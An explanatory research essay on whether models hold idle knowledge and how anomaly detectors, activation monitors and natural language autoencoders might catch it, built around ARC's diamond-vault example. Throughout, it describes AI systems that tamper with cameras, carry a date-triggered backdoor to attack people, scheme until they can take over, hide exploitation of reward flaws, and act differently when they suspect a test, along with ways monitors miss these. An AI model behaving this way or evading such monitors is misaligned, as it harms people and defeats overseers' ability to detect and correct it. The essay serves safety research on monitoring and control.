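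The owner could write a list of behaviours before examining the model, instead of limiting readouts. The list might include the camera, the plate and the answers to 100 questions. Nobody could then add a special readout to get the verdict they wanted. The sealed note would not count, because it affects nothing on the list, but the readable note would count if one of the questions was about the diamond. The factors of 8051 would count only if explaining something on the list required them.

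A list is limited to what its author thought of. An owner who had never considered fake diamonds might leave them out, and the predictor would then count as not knowing about them. A longer list would help if the owner scored each item separately, so that rarely needed facts still counted.

### Facts that the model computed

A definition that may seem simpler requires the model itself to have computed the fact. Under this definition, a model that copies 8051 does not know its factors, because it does no factoring. The sealed note would count as knowledge, because the predictor worked out that there was a theft. The XORs that probes found in LLaMA-2-13B would also count, even if they are only by-products.

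The difficulty is deciding what a model has computed. Suppose that, for some other task, a model computes the remainder when it divides a number by each of the 21 two-digit primes. For 8051, only the remainders for 83 and 97 are zero. The model has done all the division that factoring requires, but nothing in it picks out the zeros. People could reasonably disagree about whether it has computed the factors. If we allow any alignment map, even the copying model appears to have computed them.

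The requirement therefore needs its own limit on how much computation a readout may do. Conditional usable information may be the best way to set that limit. A reader who can recognise a zero but cannot divide gets all 7.7 bits from the remainders, and much less from the number itself. By this measure, the model with the remainders has done most of the computation needed to find the factors, and the copying model has done none. The measure would give the same result even if the model never used the remainders.

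## Does it matter for safety if idle information is missed?

The vault's owner needs an alarm that sounds when someone takes the diamond. If the alarm works, the owner doesn't have to decide whether the predictor knew about the theft. Christiano similarly proposed to do without the word "know". Missing an idle note about a theft would therefore do little harm, provided that every theft also changes something the predictor uses.

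### An alarm that doesn't depend on the theft note

A robber who wants the footage to look normal after a theft has to loop the camera or put a fake on the pedestal. A predictor that still gets the footage right has presumably taken account of that, and Christiano's proposal, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, relies on this. The owner explains why the predictor forecast that the footage would show a diamond on trusted nights, when the diamond really was there. If that explanation doesn't cover the forecast for a new night, the owner can raise the alarm without knowing what happened.

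Mark Xu, who worked on this method at ARC, compared it with quality control in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A factory can reject any widget whose measurements are several standard deviations from the average. The owner instead has to compare how the predictor arrives at the footage from night to night, because the robber has faked the footage and measuring it would not help. The test is whether the predictor handles a night in the usual way, regardless of how ordinary or unusual the night looks.

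The toy predictor forecasts a diamond if the feed is looped or its note records no theft. On trusted nights the feed is live and nobody steals anything, so the predictor forecasts a diamond because the note records no theft. On a night with a theft and a looped feed, it still forecasts a diamond, but only because of the loop signal. Reversing the note would not change the forecast, so the information about the theft is idle that night. The alarm still goes off, because the explanation from trusted nights no longer holds.

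The choice of test affects how many alarms are false. If the feed is looped on 50% of nights, an alarm triggered by the loop signal goes off on all of those nights, but a theft occurs on only one in ten of them. An alarm triggered by failures of the usual explanation goes off on 5% of nights, and a theft occurs on every one.

Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, suggested that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. He thought that if a robber acted and the diamond still appeared on camera for the normal reason, we could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond.

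That claim is about what happens in the vault, while the check examines what happens in the predictor. Tampering can change the vault without changing how the predictor works, as when a robber swapped in a perfect fake and the copying predictor carried on as usual. Clumsy tampering leaves marks on the footage that a predictor has to account for, but a perfect fake leaves none, so a predictor that computes no more than it needs to can be right without detecting the swap.

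How much this matters depends on the predictor's training. A predictor that always copies the last frame would be wrong whenever a robber openly carried the diamond away, and it would be useless for choosing between plans. Training on visible thefts would push it to represent what happens to the diamond. It would then predict an empty pedestal after a theft unless it also represented the fake, so its predictions would depend on information that the check could detect.

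### A date check that never changed in training

Xu also discussed an AI system that checks every day whether day 50 has arrived, and attacks people if it has. Training covers the first 40 days, and people then use the system until day 60.

An explanation of why the system behaved well in training has to include why the attacking branch never ran, which is that the date check always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so that step of the explanation no longer holds. The owner can flag this change without knowing what the attacking branch does.

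The same reasoning covers a theft note that affects the output only after a trigger. A full explanation of the ordinary outputs has to include a step stating that the trigger is absent, because that is why the note makes no difference. This step fails when the trigger appears, so the check would detect the note's change of role when it happened. It would detect nothing earlier, because the note could switch on and off without contradicting any step. A sealed note can never start to affect the output while the predictor's weights stay fixed.

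Flagging every constant that changes also produces false alarms. A system trained only on dates before 2024 would raise a false alarm on January 1, 2024. Xu thought this was tolerable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. After a million trusted samples, something the owner has never seen should turn up in only about one in a million new inputs.

This estimate is right for one kind of event but can be too low for all of them together. If an event has probability p each night, the chance that it is missing from n trusted nights and then happens on the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. That is at most about 1/(2.718n), or 0.37 in a million when n is a million. But if 10,000 unrelated kinds of event each had about that chance, the owner could expect a false alarm on roughly 0.4% of nights. Filan raised a similar worry with the example of an AI journalist and a brief revolt in Russia,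 since some kind of rare news happens often.

### When the cameras show the truth

Suppose the vault holds a sheet of paper with a secret formula, and an intruder photographs it and leaves. The vault's camera is pointed at the sheet and does not catch the intruder, and it correctly shows the sheet still on the pedestal. The predictor may have picked up the shutter click and recorded that someone copied the formula, but it does not need that record to predict the vault camera's image.

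An anomaly check would not flag this night, which is correct by its own standard, because nothing about the picture has an unusual cause. The argument that tampering reveals the theft doesn't apply, because the intruder didn't need to tamper with anything. Christiano's definition of "not stealing" doesn't help either, because the owner cared about the secret, not the paper.

This differs from a harm hidden by corrupted sensors. Xu described an AI system that kills everyone and hacks the cameras and heartbeat monitors so they keep showing healthy people. A person with access to every sensor could not tell what had happened. But the system's reasons for expecting those readings would be very different from the ordinary ones, so the check might catch this case.

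An AI system could also cause harm without deceiving anyone. Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, points out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that an AI system might steal the diamond without faking the footage if it knew that people were no longer watching closely enough to stop it. The predicted footage would then show an empty pedestal, and the owner could spot the problem without any theory of explanation.

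In the case of the copied formula, the owner could add a prediction that depends on whether the formula was copied, such as whether a rival company will release a similar product next year. If the predictor used its record of the shutter to make that prediction, the record would no longer be idle. But the owner would have to think of the right consequence in advance, and some secrets cause harm without producing anything a sensor could record.

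### Notes that something else reads later

The vault's predictor supplies footage to a separate search that chooses a plan. Suppose engineers later replace the search with a planner that also reads the predictor's activations. The planner could learn to loop the camera only when the theft note is on. The predictor's weights are unchanged, and the explanation of its footage still omits the note, so a check on the predictor alone would miss the note's new use. A check on the planner's choices could catch it, because the planner never looped the camera on trusted nights.

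Something similar happens inside language models, where later steps can read what earlier steps computed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that turns activations into English. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the tool's text mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end that line with "rabbit". An explanation of only the next word, "His", might well have left out the rabbit.

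In another test, they asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The readings suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that answer later. A separate method that traces causal effects supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the question. The early answer was probably idle when the model wrote the tool call, which needed only the numbers in the question, but it determined the model's reply to the user.

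So the check has to cover every step and every component that might read the information. If it does, an owner who misses a fact while it is idle loses some warning time but can still catch the fact when the model uses it. Warning time can matter a good deal. Christiano hoped that people could respond to an alarm by shutting the model down and retraining it on the case that set it off. He accepted that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people could not judge the case after the check had flagged it.

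### Telling harmful novelty from harmless novelty

Matolcsi doubts that a check on reasons can separate tampering from harmless surprises. Suppose no night in the trusted set involved nanobots. Then one night a robber sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI system builds its own swarm, which shoots them down, so the diamond falls back into place. The camera shows the diamond because it is there, but the events that kept it there are unlike any in the trusted set. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this night and exclude tampering.

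ARC's researchers agreed that such nights would cause false alarms. Matolcsi expected these alarms to be common, perhaps occurring whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill, while colleagues expected them only after stranger events. Matolcsi admits this disagreement is hard to pin down, because nobody has a working algorithm whose alarms they could count.

Xu responded to similar cases by saying that a model can handle new inputs with reasoning it has already learned. For example, a model that has learned to add can add larger numbers than it saw in training, and a check should treat that as normal. Filan replied that this depends on how broadly we describe the reasoning. If the description is general enough, learning chess and planning a war might both count as familiar kinds of thinking, and so might "waiting until I can take over", even on the day the model stops waiting.

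Matolcsi makes the same point about a scheming model, one that behaves well only to gain power later. When it turns on people, it acts for the same reason as before, to do whatever is most useful for gaining power. A narrower description would count the betrayal as new, but narrower descriptions also flag more drills and nanobots.

One proposal from ARC tries to distinguish tampering from honest defence by deleting half of the AI system's actions and using the predictor to work out what the cameras would then show. If the actions were tampering, one camera might show a diamond and another an empty pedestal, whereas with an honest defence all the cameras would show the same outcome, even if the diamond were gone. This test could flag tampering without anyone having to decide whether the predictor's predictions used the information about the theft.

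Matolcsi calls the idea clever and lists several ways it could fail. If the system hires people to do the tampering, removing part of the plan may mean nobody gets hired, so the cameras still agree. If a robber attacks the cameras while the system honestly defends them, removing half the defence leaves some cameras working and others not, which looks like tampering by the system.

### Watching what matters or watching everything

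The owner could instead monitor the activations directly and flag any night when they look unusual. A monitor that covers all the activations could detect idle information, since the sealed theft note and the record of the copied formula are both there.

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why ARC did not want to rely on a simple outlier test. The test treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that depends on a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them. Neyman's alternative is to find the features that causally explain why the model does well on trusted inputs and monitor only those. If the same features account for the model's success on a new input, the input passes.

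This policy ignores idle facts by design, which should reduce false alarms. Suppose that 10 features explain the footage, that the predictor has 990 others, and that each of these 1,000 features independently goes outside its normal range on one harmless night in 10,000. Monitoring only the 10 would give a false alarm on about 0.1% of harmless nights, compared with about 9.5% for monitoring all 1,000. Most of the false alarms from monitoring all 1,000 would concern things that affect nothing.

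Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors of both kinds on quirky models, which answer correctly for "Alice" but not for "Bob". In the original version of these tasks, a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each type. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names and tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each type. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, in every task but one, so some of the earlier success, including the 0.95 that Mallen and colleagues reported, may have come from recognising the name.

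One kind of detector looked for unusual activations. Another estimated how much ablating each attention head would change the model's answer, and looked for unusual patterns in these effects. A third looked for unusual patterns in the estimated effects of ablating each head on the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the model's answers. The scores below are for detectors that flag a prompt if it lies far from its nearest trusted neighbours. They are averages over tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

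| What the detector measures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effects on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Estimated effects on a probe for the answer | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Watching effects was no better on average than watching activations, so these results give little support to the idea that watching effects reduces false alarms. The two approaches did detect somewhat different things. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two activation detectors had a correlation of 0.97, while those of an activation detector and an effects detector had a correlation of 0.60. In a number of cases, activation detectors did no better than guessing and effects detectors did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. Simply combining the two kinds of detector did not help.

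These averages combine very different results across tasks. On addition, detectors for Llama averaged 0.932 and the best scored 1.000. On a task about city populations, detectors for Mistral averaged 0.909, but detectors for Llama averaged 0.494, although Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. On sentiment judgments, detectors averaged 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that these methods might be useful where the stakes are low.

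Detection worked about as well when the Alice-type and Bob-type answers agreed. For Mistral, the activation detector in the table scored 0.841 on those questions and 0.807 on the others. So a detector can sometimes recognise a different way of reaching an answer even when the answer is unchanged, which is encouraging for the vault, where the footage looks the same with or without a theft. But the models did use the type of name to decide how to answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a detector would notice a fact the model never used.

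Writing for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano had suggested less artificial tests. For example, a model may have a character in a story answer a question wrongly because the model does not know the answer, or because it predicts that the character would not know. A detector given only examples of the first kind of mistake should flag the second. This would directly test whether anomaly detection can distinguish ignorance from knowledge that does not show in the output.

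### Turning activations into text

Monitoring a model's outputs has become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards tools that can help with safety sooner. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. One way to do that is to translate the activations into text.

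The rabbit and 491 examples both used a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

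This training gives the same reward for mentioning an idle fact as for mentioning a fact in use, if both help equally to rebuild the activation. The tool can therefore reveal facts that an explanation of the outputs would leave out. It can also miss them, because the reward depends on how much of the activation's variance a fact accounts for. Suppose an activation has 1,000 numbers, of which 999 have a variance of 1 and the last is the theft note, which is 1 on one night in ten and 0 otherwise. The note's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or about 0.009% of the total, so leaving it out would barely reduce the tool's reward.

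To test whether the model used the information in a description, the researchers edited the description, rebuilt the activation from it, and pushed the model's own activation in the direction of the change. Replacing the rabbit with a mouse, along with the related words, changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the system's instructions, even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. In both cases, the intervention was needed to show that the model used the information, because the description would have been the same if the information were idle.

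Whether information is idle matters in practice when a model suspects that people are testing it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive behaviour while coding, where the model never voiced it. The figure was under 1% for real conversations. If the suspicion is idle, the model would have behaved the same way without it, so the test results still describe its ordinary behaviour. If the suspicion affects what the model does, the results may be misleading.

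Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the readings, and that adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised them. These results support the claim that the readings track the model's suspicion, but they don't show whether the suspicion changed its decisions. In a small control sample, the tool also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was discussing how to design tests for AI models. Monitoring everything decodable makes this kind of false alarm more likely.

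Such a tool's descriptions of an activation also often include made-up details, such as a quotation that is not in the prompt, though their general themes are more reliable. A harder problem is that the tool is itself a language model and can report its own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that this happens often, and that many existing benchmarks can be solved from the conversation alone. According to its analysis, reading activations can reveal more than reading the conversation only for facts that are absent from the conversation, such as a secret trained into the model.

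Anthropic's audit experiment comes close to that test. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about flaws in the systems that score models during training, then taught it to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor using the tool found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% without the tool. But the tool had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had been trained on the same documents. Its descriptions sometimes named the fictional study, and that name could have come from what the tool learned in training. The experiment shows that the method can help an auditor uncover a secret, but it is weaker evidence that the secret was present in the particular activation.

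A tool's failure to find a fact is not good evidence that the model doesn't know it, either. *Activation oracles* are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested them on models trained to use a secret word without saying it. Training an oracle on these models' activations could make it miss the concept it was supposed to find.

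Some of the information these tools look for seems to be idle, at least for one kind of output. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites results in which a linear probe could predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, while the model's written confidence gave almost no information about correctness. A user who relied on the written confidence would miss a warning available inside the model. The signal might still affect something else, such as how the answer is worded.

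Testing how well a description predicts activity cannot settle this, because the description may capture only something that correlates with what an activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats this criticism, which OpenAI researchers had made of an earlier way of testing descriptions.

Another of Anthropic's tools, the Jacobian lens, is instead built from averaged measurements of how small changes in a model's activations affect its later computation. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, it reveals a small set of concepts that the model can put into words and that causally carry its reasoning over several steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds such intermediate concepts more reliably. A tool of this kind is a natural choice for catching the planner that has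 begun to use the theft note, but it should show nothing for a sealed note, since changing that note affects nothing later. To learn that someone had copied the formula, the owner would need a tool that also reads what the predictor does not use, and would have to accept its false alarms.
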